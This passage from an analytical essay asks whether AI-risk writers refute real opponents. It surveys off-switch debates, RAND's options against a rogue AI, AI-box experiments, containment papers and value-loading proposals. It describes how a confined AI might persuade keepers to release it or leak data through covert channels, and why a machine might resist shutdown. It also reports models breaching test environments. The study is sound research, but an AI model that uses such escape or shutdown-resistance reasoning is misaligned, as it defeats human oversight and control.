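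A researcher who was then trying to prove a general result about instrumental convergence later called the whole exchange confused. The researcher argued that both sides should have specified an environment and a range of possible objectives for the machine, then debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that training produces a machine that seeks power. The criticism is fair. Russell had shown that resisting shutdown is the best plan for one objective in one small model. Zador replied that killing everyone would almost never be the best plan, but made no calculation to support this. Gallow later attempted the missing calculation, using randomly chosen desires.

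### How much LeCun claimed

LeCun is a very prominent researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on neural networks. He made these remarks publicly and in writing, and defended them through a long argument with informed opponents. But remarks and an opinion article are weaker evidence of a serious proposal than a research paper setting out a shutdown mechanism would be.

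LeCun ranks much lower on the strength of his claim, at least for the off switch. He wrote "You can turn it off" about a robot that has finished a harmless errand. Out of context, the line would look like proof that a leading researcher thought a switch would control a superintelligence, much as Kaku's chip does. LeCun called his replies a "partial list of escalating solutions", to use if the safeguards in the objective failed. He treated the switch as one layer of protection, but he claimed that the whole collection was adequate, and did so confidently, since he extended the claim to machines more intelligent than people.

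He came nearest to claiming that a fix would be sufficient when he said that a specialised defender would win every time and that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the dangerous behaviour. The specialised defender is not one of the three simple proposals, and the terms in the objective are a version of building in good behaviour. His comments in the 2019 thread therefore don't refute the hollow-man charge about off switches. But he is a well-informed sceptic with a layered case, and risk writers have to answer opponents like him if they want to avoid the weak-man charge.

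### Shutdown as an emergency plan

Researchers who take the danger seriously now study shutdown as a practical problem. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for RAND, an American think tank, examines three drastic measures. He assumed that the AI was spreading or had already spread around the world, that it posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, and that the United States had to act alone and at short notice. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that people discussing these scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

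One measure was to explode nuclear warheads in space so that their electromagnetic pulses would destroy the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimated that one explosion would produce a strong enough field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would still cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and data centres may be well shielded. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

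A second measure was to shut down the internet. The easiest target he found was the domain name system, which turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would be even harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in service or planned. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

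The third measure was to release other AI programs against the rogue one, including a "hunter/killer" that would find and delete it. This closely resembles the defender LeCun had described six years earlier. Vermeer thought it more likely to work than the other two measures, and noted that it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. But a program independent enough to beat the rogue might be too independent for people to control, and a program with firm restraints might lose. LeCun expected the defender to win every time, but Vermeer called the outcome uncertain and the tool speculative.

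Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer to an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which is the kind of off switch most people have in mind, and wrote that they would probably be better where people can identify specific targets. His analysis therefore doesn't rule out cutting the power to an AI that runs in a few known places.

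Other work makes more detailed layer claims, focused on planning. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the harm if human oversight fails to constrain an AI. Gruetzemacher, who also reviewed Vermeer's paper, observes that very little research covers what to do after an AI has escaped control. His framework combines containing and neutralising the system with making infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

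An off switch only helps if someone is willing to use it. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* was written after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then had to take him back. It argues that the pressures that forced the board to reverse its decision would also protect a dangerous AI. A shutdown would hurt investors and customers immediately, while nobody would know what disaster it had prevented. Shutting down an AI could also be complicated. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, ran in several versions across many data centres, and Microsoft ran its own copies. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after release because users had taught it to produce offensive material, then accidentally put it back online about a week later.

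One reader of the essay drew the opposite lesson from the Altman affair. This reader thought the board lost support because it never gave a good reason, and that a shutdown with a good reason would not be reversed. Clear evidence of danger would help, but according to the essay, it may arrive late, after a series of delays that each seemed sensible.

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* proposes giving the decision to an independent body, probably in government, much as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a failing rocket. That body would need clear criteria and a shutdown system built and rehearsed in advance. The essay also recommends that no critical service depend on a single AI. It calls the off switch "an extremely questionable safety plan" even with these measures.

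Lawmakers and companies have adopted parts of such a scheme. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that human overseers be able to interrupt high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, with a stop button or something similar. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance, but this promise does not oblige anyone to switch off a model that is already running. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to the off switch of the original debate. Before they began training, developers of the most expensive models would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, though only of copies under their own control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

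## Researchers who proposed keeping AI in a sealed environment

Researchers have written about boxing in more detail than the off switch, which Turing and LeCun each covered in only a sentence or two. Several authors worked out in print how people might confine a machine smarter than themselves, the first in 1986, well before risk writers had their own institutes.

### Drexler's plan and Vinge's reply

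Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for promoting nanotechnology, counted thinking machines among the basic threats to people and to life on Earth in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). But Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Drexler thought people could constrain superhuman AI with rules or confine it physically, then safely examine and use what it produced.

Drexler made a strong claim, that people could safely use a machine that outthinks its keepers. He did not rely on the sealed environment alone, because the keepers also inspect the results and may add rules. He made the claim in a widely read book, which is better evidence of a seriously held position than LeCun's Facebook comments or Kaku's interviews.

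Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical." Suppose you were shut in your house with a limited data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you. Ten years of your planning would take about five minutes of their time. Vinge argued that over some years you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

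The difference in speed also works against the prisoner. If the masters take a minute to answer a message, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply, so it has plenty of time to plan but learns very slowly whether its plan is working. The masters could run the machine on a slower computer. Vinge called the mind in his example, which is human-like but fast, "weakly superhuman" and expected stronger kinds to differ in quality, which a slower computer would not change. He suggested that a dog's mind might live through a thousand years at high speed without reaching one human insight.

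Vinge also objected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. A sealed environment has a similar drawback, because every limit on what the machine may read or send also limits what it can do for its owners.

Vinge named Drexler as his opponent, cited his book and restated its claim before answering it, so the critics' charge that risk writers invent their opponents does not apply here. Both men saw AI as a threat, and Vinge thought it might cause human extinction. They disagreed about whether a sealed environment could contain it.

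### The argument on the mailing lists

People on internet mailing lists about future technology were having the same argument around 2000. In an October 2000 message, *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Dan doubted that a liberal democracy would keep an AI locked up for ever while it begged for a little monitored access to the web. He added that an AI with no way to communicate would be "a giant space heater".

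In June 2001 Carl Feynman posted a fuller version to SL4, a list whose members often discussed superintelligence. Another member had imagined visiting a boxed AI for half an hour, with a weapon to destroy its processor and no key to let it out. Feynman replied that keeping an AI in forever is easy, and that the hard part is deciding when to release it. In his story the AI never asks to leave. It gives each visitor something valuable, such as a drug for schizophrenia, and the grateful visitors demand wider access to the AI until the people in charge give in. If the AI is not as nice as it seems, nobody can undo the mistake. Feynman did think a superintelligence could control people's minds, but he left that out because some readers doubted it, so his argument works even if every keeper is level-headed.

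Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, mentioned various people who wanted to keep an AI in a sealed environment until it had proved itself friendly, one of whom prompted the experiment. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, recalled a man asking him yet again why people couldn't build an AI and keep it isolated in the computer, "so that it can't do any harm". Yudkowsky gave his usual answer that a superintelligence would persuade its keepers to let it out. The man replied, "I find it hard to imagine ANY possible combination of words" that would make him go against something he had firmly resolved to believe. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself and to pay the man $10 if he didn't let it out.

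The essay doesn't name the man, but Yudkowsky's July 2002 announcement, *AI-Box Experiments*, identifies the first gatekeeper as Nathan Russell (not Stuart Russell). Yudkowsky recalled the quoted words six years later and introduced them with "as they usually do", so he may have been reporting a common type of remark as much as one man's exact words.

The second gatekeeper, David McFadzean, already knew that Nathan Russell had let the AI out. He said this proved nothing about himself. After some thought, he added that he couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to make him release it.

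If nobody can persuade the keeper to let the AI out, the box needs little other protection, so both men came close to claiming that a box would be enough. They were sincere enough to bet that they couldn't be persuaded. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that he would play only against people who advocated a box for superhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Risk writers therefore didn't invent these people. But neither man is known to have published a detailed plan, and the views of two mailing-list members are little evidence of what AI researchers thought.

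### The rules and results of the AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky wrote a suggested set of rules after the second game. The players in the first two games had agreed only to secrecy and a two-hour minimum, though he said he had followed the later rules that applied to him in both.

Under those rules, the person playing the AI may promise anything within the story but may not offer the gatekeeper anything in real life. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper doesn't count, and neither does winning a smaller concession that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic and flat refusal, but must decide alone. If the gatekeeper asks to test something the AI has said, the AI player decides what the test shows.

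*Shut up and do the impossible!* gives the results of all five games that Yudkowsky played:

| Game | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released the AI |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Released the AI |
| Third game | Not named | Offers of thousands of dollars | Released the AI |
| Fourth game | Not named | Offers of thousands of dollars | Kept the AI in |
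| Fifth game | Not named | Offers of thousands of dollars | Kept the AI in |

When the programmer Hal Finney marvelled that two hours had been enough, Yudkowsky told the list that the second game had run to about four. Yudkowsky paid if he lost in the first two games, while in the later ones the gatekeepers offered to pay if he won. He thought these gatekeepers were more curious than convinced. He stopped after the fifth game because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

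In the first two games, two men who had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded released the AI. Two games are enough to support the narrow conclusion that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists.

Five games are too few to measure how often people would release an AI. Yudkowsky won three of them. Even if the players had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15% to 95%, and these players were volunteers. He won both games with small stakes and only one of the three with large ones, which might mean that people are less likely to release the AI when more money is at stake. But if money made no difference, there would still be a 30% chance that his three wins included both small-stakes games.

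The players agreed never to reveal what they said. Yudkowsky explained in the same thread that he didn't want people to read the transcripts and conclude that they would have held out. That is a reasonable worry, but secrecy also prevents readers from finding out whether a gatekeeper released the AI for a reason that would persuade a real gatekeeper, or because it was only a game and $10 was a small price for an interesting result. One list member called the whole idea ridiculous and asked what such experiments would prove. Finney, in the same thread, wanted the public to question gatekeepers before they played, to show how committed they were and why they wanted the AI kept in.

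The results are also hard to apply to a real box. A real keeper could run independent tests, consult colleagues or end the conversation. A real AI could escape by trickery or by persuading someone less careful than the keeper, and it would presumably be better at persuasion than Yudkowsky. His three wins and two losses therefore don't show whether a box would hold a superintelligence. He himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

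Yudkowsky also expected people to keep proposing confinement. When Colin Hales suggested that an AI able to argue its way out would never be confined in the first place, Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he predicted that people would then argue for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory. He thought such variations would be moot if someone could clearly demonstrate that people cannot keep the AI in, but five games fall well short of that.

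### Chalmers's leakproof world

In a talk in autumn 2009, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating AI inside a simulated world that people build and monitor. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, the AI would receive no input from outside, development would go slowly, and the simulation would contain no "red pills", a term from the film *The Matrix* for anything that lets an inhabitant leave. Chalmers reportedly called this the most plausible route to superintelligence and also the safest, and said it would let people control the effects of an intelligence explosion.

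Chalmers claimed much less when he published the argument in 2010. He wrote that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". He argued that people have to observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe affects them. The builders will also have some way to give the AI access to the real world, since many of its benefits depend on that. A superintelligence that understands human psychology can then work out how to get the builders to grant that access. He cited Yudkowsky's experiment in a footnote to this argument.

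Chalmers concluded that people would also have to stop information from leaking in. They could not talk to the AI or let it read human writing, and they would have to remove clues that somebody had designed its world. Even then, he thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

Chalmers still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages, when the machines would be only somewhat more capable than people. He expected the method to allow an initial period in which people could watch the systems without giving them control over anything, and he thought it almost certainly safer than building AI with a physical body. If the systems seemed benign, people could allow limited communication and later grant access to the real world. If not, people could leave them isolated and slow the simulation down. He thought switching it off might be out of the question, because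 that would be "a form of genocide" if the inhabitants were conscious.

The plan has a weakness even for early systems. It is mainly meant to show whether an AI is benign before it meets people, but observers can't learn how an AI would treat people if it knows nothing about them. They could watch how it treats the other inhabitants of its world and hope that it would treat people the same way. Letting it learn about humans would make the test more informative, but would also make the box less secure.

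Chalmers was closer to the risk writers than to the sceptics. He did not campaign on AI risk, and he declined to judge whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, but he expected disaster, by human standards, if a powerful AI had the wrong values.

### Oracles and containers

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, joined the mailing-list discussion in July 2002. He liked the idea of playing the game with a committee of gatekeepers and thought of trying it with his gaming group. In 2012, he and his Future of Humanity Institute colleagues Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong published *Thinking Inside the Box*, one of the most thorough studies of boxing. They went through ways of controlling an Oracle AI, from physical isolation to shaping its goals, and criticised each. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

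Yampolskiy responded to Chalmers the same year in *Leakproofing the Singularity*. He started from the problem of how to stop an ordinary program from leaking the data it handles, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson had described in 1973. A program can leak data through unintended channels, for example by varying how heavily it uses a shared processor to send a signal to another program. Yampolskiy defined the AI version of the problem as preventing any unauthorised exchange of information, through official or hidden channels, and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. He claimed only that it might delay the harmful effects of a superintelligence while people benefited from it.

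In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy proposed a more modest use for the box. It would hold a system of unknown ability long enough for people to learn something about it, rather than hold a superintelligence forever. They assumed that a sensible team would test a new system before using it, and pointed out that the test could be dangerous if the system had a reason to tamper with it or to copy itself elsewhere. They surveyed what a container would need to make such tests safe and reliable, and which weaknesses engineers still had to fix.

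### Whether only worried people proposed careful boxes

| Proposal | What the box is for | Strength of the claim | Was the author worried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Using a superhuman machine's results | Near sufficiency, with inspection and possibly rules | Yes |
| Nathan Russell and McFadzean, 2002 | Holding an AI until people trust it | Near sufficiency | Enough to want a box |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Studying early systems | Layer | Yes, with reservations |
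| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | Getting answers | Layer | Yes |
| Yampolskiy, 2012 | Getting answers and delaying harm | Layer | Yes |
| Babcock and colleagues, 2016 | Testing | Layer | Yes |

The most careful proposals came largely from people who worried about AI, and the three latest came from established risk writers and their collaborators. Neither Drexler nor Chalmers had made AI risk his main subject, but both thought the danger was real. Stuart Russell rejected the simple version of boxing, but wrote in *Human Compatible* that he would favour an oracle if he knew superintelligence was only a decade away.

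This pattern arises partly because people who think the danger is remote have little reason to design a container, just as they have little reason to design an off switch. The search for such proposals is also skewed, because Yampolskiy helped compile the main catalogues of them, and sceptics mostly argued in interviews and opinion pieces. A sceptical engineer who assumed that a competent laboratory would isolate a dangerous program might never have written that down. Computer security researchers who weren't worried about superintelligence did careful work on isolation, but they had ordinary programs in mind.

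Serious people did propose a box, but most of them had already accepted the standard refutation and were asking what a box could still do. Risk writers therefore can't cite these papers as evidence that sceptics relied on boxes. Drexler, who added inspection, and a few members of mailing lists came nearest to the view that risk writers usually refute.

### Isolation in practice

AI developers use isolation as one layer of protection, routinely testing models in isolated environments and then releasing many of them to the public. They have dropped the condition that mattered most to Chalmers, since the models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before testing begins.

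In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, and in September the AI company Anthropic reported isolation failures in which models had breached a test environment or people had misconfigured one. These failures bear more on the claim that isolation is useful as one layer of protection than on the claim that it is sufficient. Vinge and Yudkowsky argued that a box would fail because the AI inside would be so much cleverer than its keepers, but a badly configured box can fail to contain a much weaker AI. Better engineering can reduce configuration errors, but it can't do much about a keeper who wants to let the AI out.

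## Researchers who proposed building in good behaviour

If an AI had no inclination to do harm, it would matter much less whether its keeper let it out. Researchers have proposed four ways to build such an AI: write fixed rules into it, give it a benevolent objective, have it learn values from people, or make it very intelligent and expect goodness to follow. Each idea had different supporters and fails for different reasons, so an argument that refutes fixed rules such as Asimov's laws may not apply to the proposal that machines learn values.

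### Asimov's laws as a design

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, treated Asimov's first law, which forbids robots from harming humans, as an engineering problem. The first law takes priority over the second and third, which require robots to obey orders and protect themselves. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless their builders had a credible way to make them safe. They had ordinary software in mind. For example, a program told to bring disk use below 90% might do so by deleting irreplaceable files.

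They translated "harm" into two kinds of instruction. Let *C* be a condition, *W*₀ the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*th of its *n* actions.

- **dont-disturb(*C*)**: any instance of *C* that is true in *W*₀ must also be true in every later state, from *W*₁ to *W*ₙ.
- **restore(*C*)**: any instance of *C* that is true in *W*₀ must be true again in the final state *W*ₙ, unless the order itself requires it to be false.

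The agent gives dont-disturb priority over its orders, and its orders priority over restore. Suppose dont-disturb protects the condition that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before the agent adds "delete paper.tex" to its plan, it checks the action's effects against this condition and finds a violation. It can then copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free space. If neither is possible, it refuses the order.

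Unlike Asimov's laws, dont-disturb instructions can't conflict with one another. Each forbids only making things worse, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Weld and Etzioni had much more trouble with the part of Asimov's first law that forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. They expected people to find a protective agent extremely annoying, and thought it might reject useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

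Their method also assumed that the agent knows the whole initial state of the world, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a predictable effect. Somebody has to write the list of protected conditions, and the agent can disturb anything the list omits. Weld and Etzioni said that they weren't claiming to have found the "right" way to formalise the law, and that their work raised more questions than it answered. They were trying to make the programs of the 1990s safer, and made no claim about superintelligence.

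Cruder versions of the idea did circulate among engineers. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a rescue-robot researcher complains about graduate students who want to build robots that meet Asimov's three laws and so interact perfectly with people. The researcher also once heard a colleague tell the press that a robot obeyed the first law because it could avoid people, when it was only avoiding heat sources.

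In 2009 a panel convened by the president of the AAAI, a leading society of AI researchers, reviewed work on guiding the behaviour of autonomous systems. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the panel said that readers of Asimov could see some of this work as a formal study of controls like his laws of robotics. But the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen, so it had no reason to ask whether such controls would restrain a superintelligence.

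Etzioni became a prominent sceptic about AI risk. According to Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated*, he later offered regulators new rules to replace Asimov's, including one that would require an AI to disclose that it is not human.

The critics' charge is therefore strongest for Asimov's laws. Some engineers borrowed from them, but none of these researchers claimed that the laws would make a superintelligence safe. Researchers did study the narrower idea of constraints that override an agent's orders. Weld and Etzioni's disk-cleaning program is an early example of what safety researchers now call the problem of side effects.

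### Machines rewarded for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rejected Asimov's laws. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he objected that laws are always ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, which human happiness would reward and unhappiness would punish. Finally, the machines would learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would treat the predictions as rewards too. He expected the public to support regulations requiring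 every intelligent machine to love people in this way.

Hibbard offered the design, and a law to enforce it, as the solution in his published writing on superintelligence. He was more clearly making a serious claim that a fix would be sufficient than Turing, Kaku or LeCun were when they discussed an off switch. However, he also thought a badly designed superintelligence would be very dangerous.

Yudkowsky attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes his message, in which he argued that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could satisfy its goal with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work while it was too weak to do either. In 2006 he circulated a draft book chapter with a more famous version of the argument, in which the machine fills the galaxy with microscopic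 smiling faces.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrates the underlying problem with a story about the US Army that he admits may not be true. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly. But the Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance on other photographs, because the researchers took all their tank pictures on cloudy days and the network has learned to recognise clouds.

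Examples alone can't settle what a machine learns. If there are *N* possible pictures and people have labelled *k* of them as "smile" or "not a smile", then 2^(*N*−*k*) different rules agree with every label. For black-and-white pictures of three pixels, *N* is 8, and five labels still leave eight rules. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so *N* is 2^65,536, and people could label only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and it may not generalise the way people intended.

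In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the galaxy of smiling faces was absurd because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In the mailing-list thread *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, and asked Yudkowsky not to assume "a poor implementation" of Hibbard's idea.

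In Hibbard's 2001 design, the superintelligence may well know the difference between a smiley and a face, but its reward comes from a recogniser that engineers copied from much simpler machines. If the recogniser accepts smileys, the superintelligence gets its reward for making them, even if it knows they aren't faces. Hibbard's promise of a superhuman recogniser therefore improved on the proposal Yudkowsky had quoted.

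A better recogniser helps, but high accuracy in tests is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in a million of the things a powerful machine could make. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen things would find no mistakes about 99% of the time. But a machine that seeks the largest reward for the least effort would tend to find those mistakes, because a sculpture of a smile is much easier to produce than a happy person.

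Even a perfect smile recogniser would leave a problem, because a smile is only a sign of happiness. Yudkowsky imagined the machine wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. By 2004 Hibbard had revised the plan so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, guided by people's agreement. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things that resemble programmers and have them agree to whatever was easiest to make.

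In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different error from the one about smileys: the AI would earn more reward by modifying people until they were easier to satisfy. He credited the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem and said that the smiley-face argument was now moot. The drug example in Yudkowsky's 2003 message had come close to the point about modifying people.

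Yudkowsky wrote that he was not attacking a straw man, because a peer-reviewed journal had published Hibbard's proposal and Hibbard had later written a whole book about it. He overstated the claim about the journal, since the article was an informal column in a computer graphics publication and opens with an admission that it is off the column's usual subject. But the proposal was more than a passing remark, because Hibbard presented it again at a 2004 AAAI symposium and in a 2008 journal paper.

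The quotation in Yudkowsky's draft chapter also ends just before Hibbard's warning against reducing a machine's values to a single number. Hibbard noted that a machine that maximises average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, and he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. The omission makes Hibbard look more careless than he was, but his proposal still fails because he gave no method for building a mother's love into a machine.

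In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (June 2006) explained to Hibbard why the chapter singled him out. The book's editors had asked for quotations from specific people who held the views under attack. In most cases Yudkowsky felt he couldn't supply them, because people had made the arguments in conversation or on email lists, and nobody expects a quick email to meet the standard of a journal article. He said that any number of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had made this kind himself for some years. Yudkowsky had a stake in the matter, but he gave this account before critics had said much about the missing names, and it explains why a reader who searches only published papers will find so few people who held these views.

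### An AI that understands what people mean

Hibbard's recogniser has to work before the machine becomes very intelligent. Other researchers proposed waiting until a machine understands people well, then asking it to respect what it understands about them.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued for building in good behaviour in a 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In the manuscript of the review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called understanding present-day human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom's superintelligence was supposed to be a master manipulator, and Davis argued that nobody can manipulate people well without knowing what they consider moral. He saw no technical difficulty in getting a machine with that knowledge to follow the morality it understands.

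Davis suggested a minimum standard. The builders would name a collection of admirable people who are now dead and tell the AI, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." They have to be dead so that the AI cannot change their minds, and it would know their views from biographies on the web. Davis meant the standard to be strict enough to rule out exterminating or enslaving humanity, not to guide everyday decisions. He distrusted Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence might discover a better morality, and wrote that he would feel safer with one that followed the morality of 1700.

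*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published in February 2015, called the review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's core assumptions. The reply argued that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It also raised a problem with when to write the instruction. If programmers write it before the machine understands much, they must define "admirable people" and "disapprove" in code and will probably make mistakes. If they wait until the machine understands those words, it will already be very capable, and they will need some other reason to trust it.

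The objection depends on the order in which a machine acquires knowledge and goals. Today's language models learn a lot about human morality from text before their developers train them to behave in a particular way, and people still dispute how far this weakens it. Developers no longer have to define every word in code, but they must still find out whether the training produced a machine that follows the standard or one that only knows what the standard requires.

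Davis, a computer scientist writing in a leading AI journal, also made the unusually strong claim that people can build an off switch that the machines Bostrom feared couldn't block. He wrote that any robot with a tendency to preserve itself should have such a switch, and that this is "very easily done, since we are building them". Engineers would hide a device inside the robot that cuts the power, or sets off a small grenade, when it receives a signal. Davis argued that the robot probably couldn't find out how the device works and "certainly cannot prevent it".

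Besides the switch, he wanted conventional programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons, and he had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. His position therefore combined several safeguards, like LeCun's, but his confidence in the switch was exactly what Omohundro and Russell were arguing against. A hidden grenade would stop one robot but not copies of its software elsewhere.

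Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, went further than Davis and argued that the disasters in the literature are logically incoherent. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took as his main target a machine that is told to make people happy and concludes that it should rewire their brains or put them all on a drug. His argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning, its concepts and its design can contain mistakes.
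2. Its programmers would tell it that the drug plan is the result of such a mistake.
3. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not.
4. A machine that could ignore so large a contradiction would have made similar blunders throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

The weak point is the word "mistake", which covers both false beliefs and wrongly written goals. A more intelligent machine will tend to correct a false belief, such as a misjudgement of how a drug affects people. But a machine can have a goal its programmers didn't intend without having any false beliefs, and it may even know that they made an error when they wrote the goal. People are in a similar position when they use contraception. Evolution produced sexual desire because it led to children, but learning this doesn't oblige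 anyone to have them.

Loosemore's more promising suggestion was to add code that checks plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had called such checks an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. In a longer version of the paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Loosemore replied that the machine would have to check before rewiring anyone, and that a "trivial change in the order of directives" would put checking ahead of efficiency.

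If the order of directives matters, though, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee safety, and the designers have to get the design right. That may take more than changing the order. The machine has to ask the programmers about every plan that matters, describe each one honestly and leave them free to say no. It can fail at any of these while still obeying an instruction to check.

Loosemore also blamed the disasters on an old-fashioned picture of AI, in which a system reasons with explicit logical statements and assigns a number to how desirable each outcome is. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals would then be spread throughout the system, so no single badly worded goal could control the whole system. He cited the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples,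 but they show that such minds can be cruel as well as sane. He was right that later progress would owe more to neural networks than to explicit logic.

His argument rests on a common idea, that a clever enough machine will take instructions as people mean them. Yampolskiy's list of objections includes it as "If AI is as Capable as You Say, It Will not Make Dumb Mistakes", and Hibbard's reply about the smileys relies on it too. Davis and Loosemore both defended it in print, so risk writers certainly didn't make up the researchers who believe it.

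### Goodness from intelligence alone

Davis wanted to give the machine an instruction, but some people have expected a superintelligence to behave well without one. The best-documented example is Yudkowsky himself.

Yudkowsky recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, an autobiographical essay on Read the Sequences, that as a teenager in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right and would understand it better than people could. In December 1998 he defended the idea against Bostrom on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that if an act really is the moral thing to do, people can rely on superintelligent beings to be bound by the same reasoning. He added that if morality did not bind them, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom answered that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that he didn't see why this should stop being possible above some threshold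 of intelligence.

Yudkowsky then worked out what he regarded as a formal argument. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, nothing anyone does matters, so people may as well plan for the case in which it does. In that case, a superintelligence will discover the meaning and act on it. He later concluded that the flaw was his assumption that whatever is right must also compel every possible mind. This assumption leaves out the case that now worries risk writers, in which some things do matter and the machine knows this but isn't motivated by it.

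Yudkowsky gave the view up slowly. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, on Read the Sequences, in 2001 he was still fighting a "rearguard action", finding new reasons for the same plan without admitting that he had been wrong. That year he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design for a benevolent machine, which he later cited to Hibbard as a legitimate example of what not to do. He now considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

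Yudkowsky wasn't an established researcher in 1998, but he certainly meant it, since he founded an institute two years later to build such a machine. Bostrom's reply to him is an early form of the orthogonality thesis Bostrom published in 2012. Here a risk writer was refuting someone who held the view and argued back. Yudkowsky's 1998 belief was still common enough in 2021 for Yampolskiy to list it, but it has produced little research, perhaps because people who hold it have nothing to build.

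### Submission, empathy and maternal instincts

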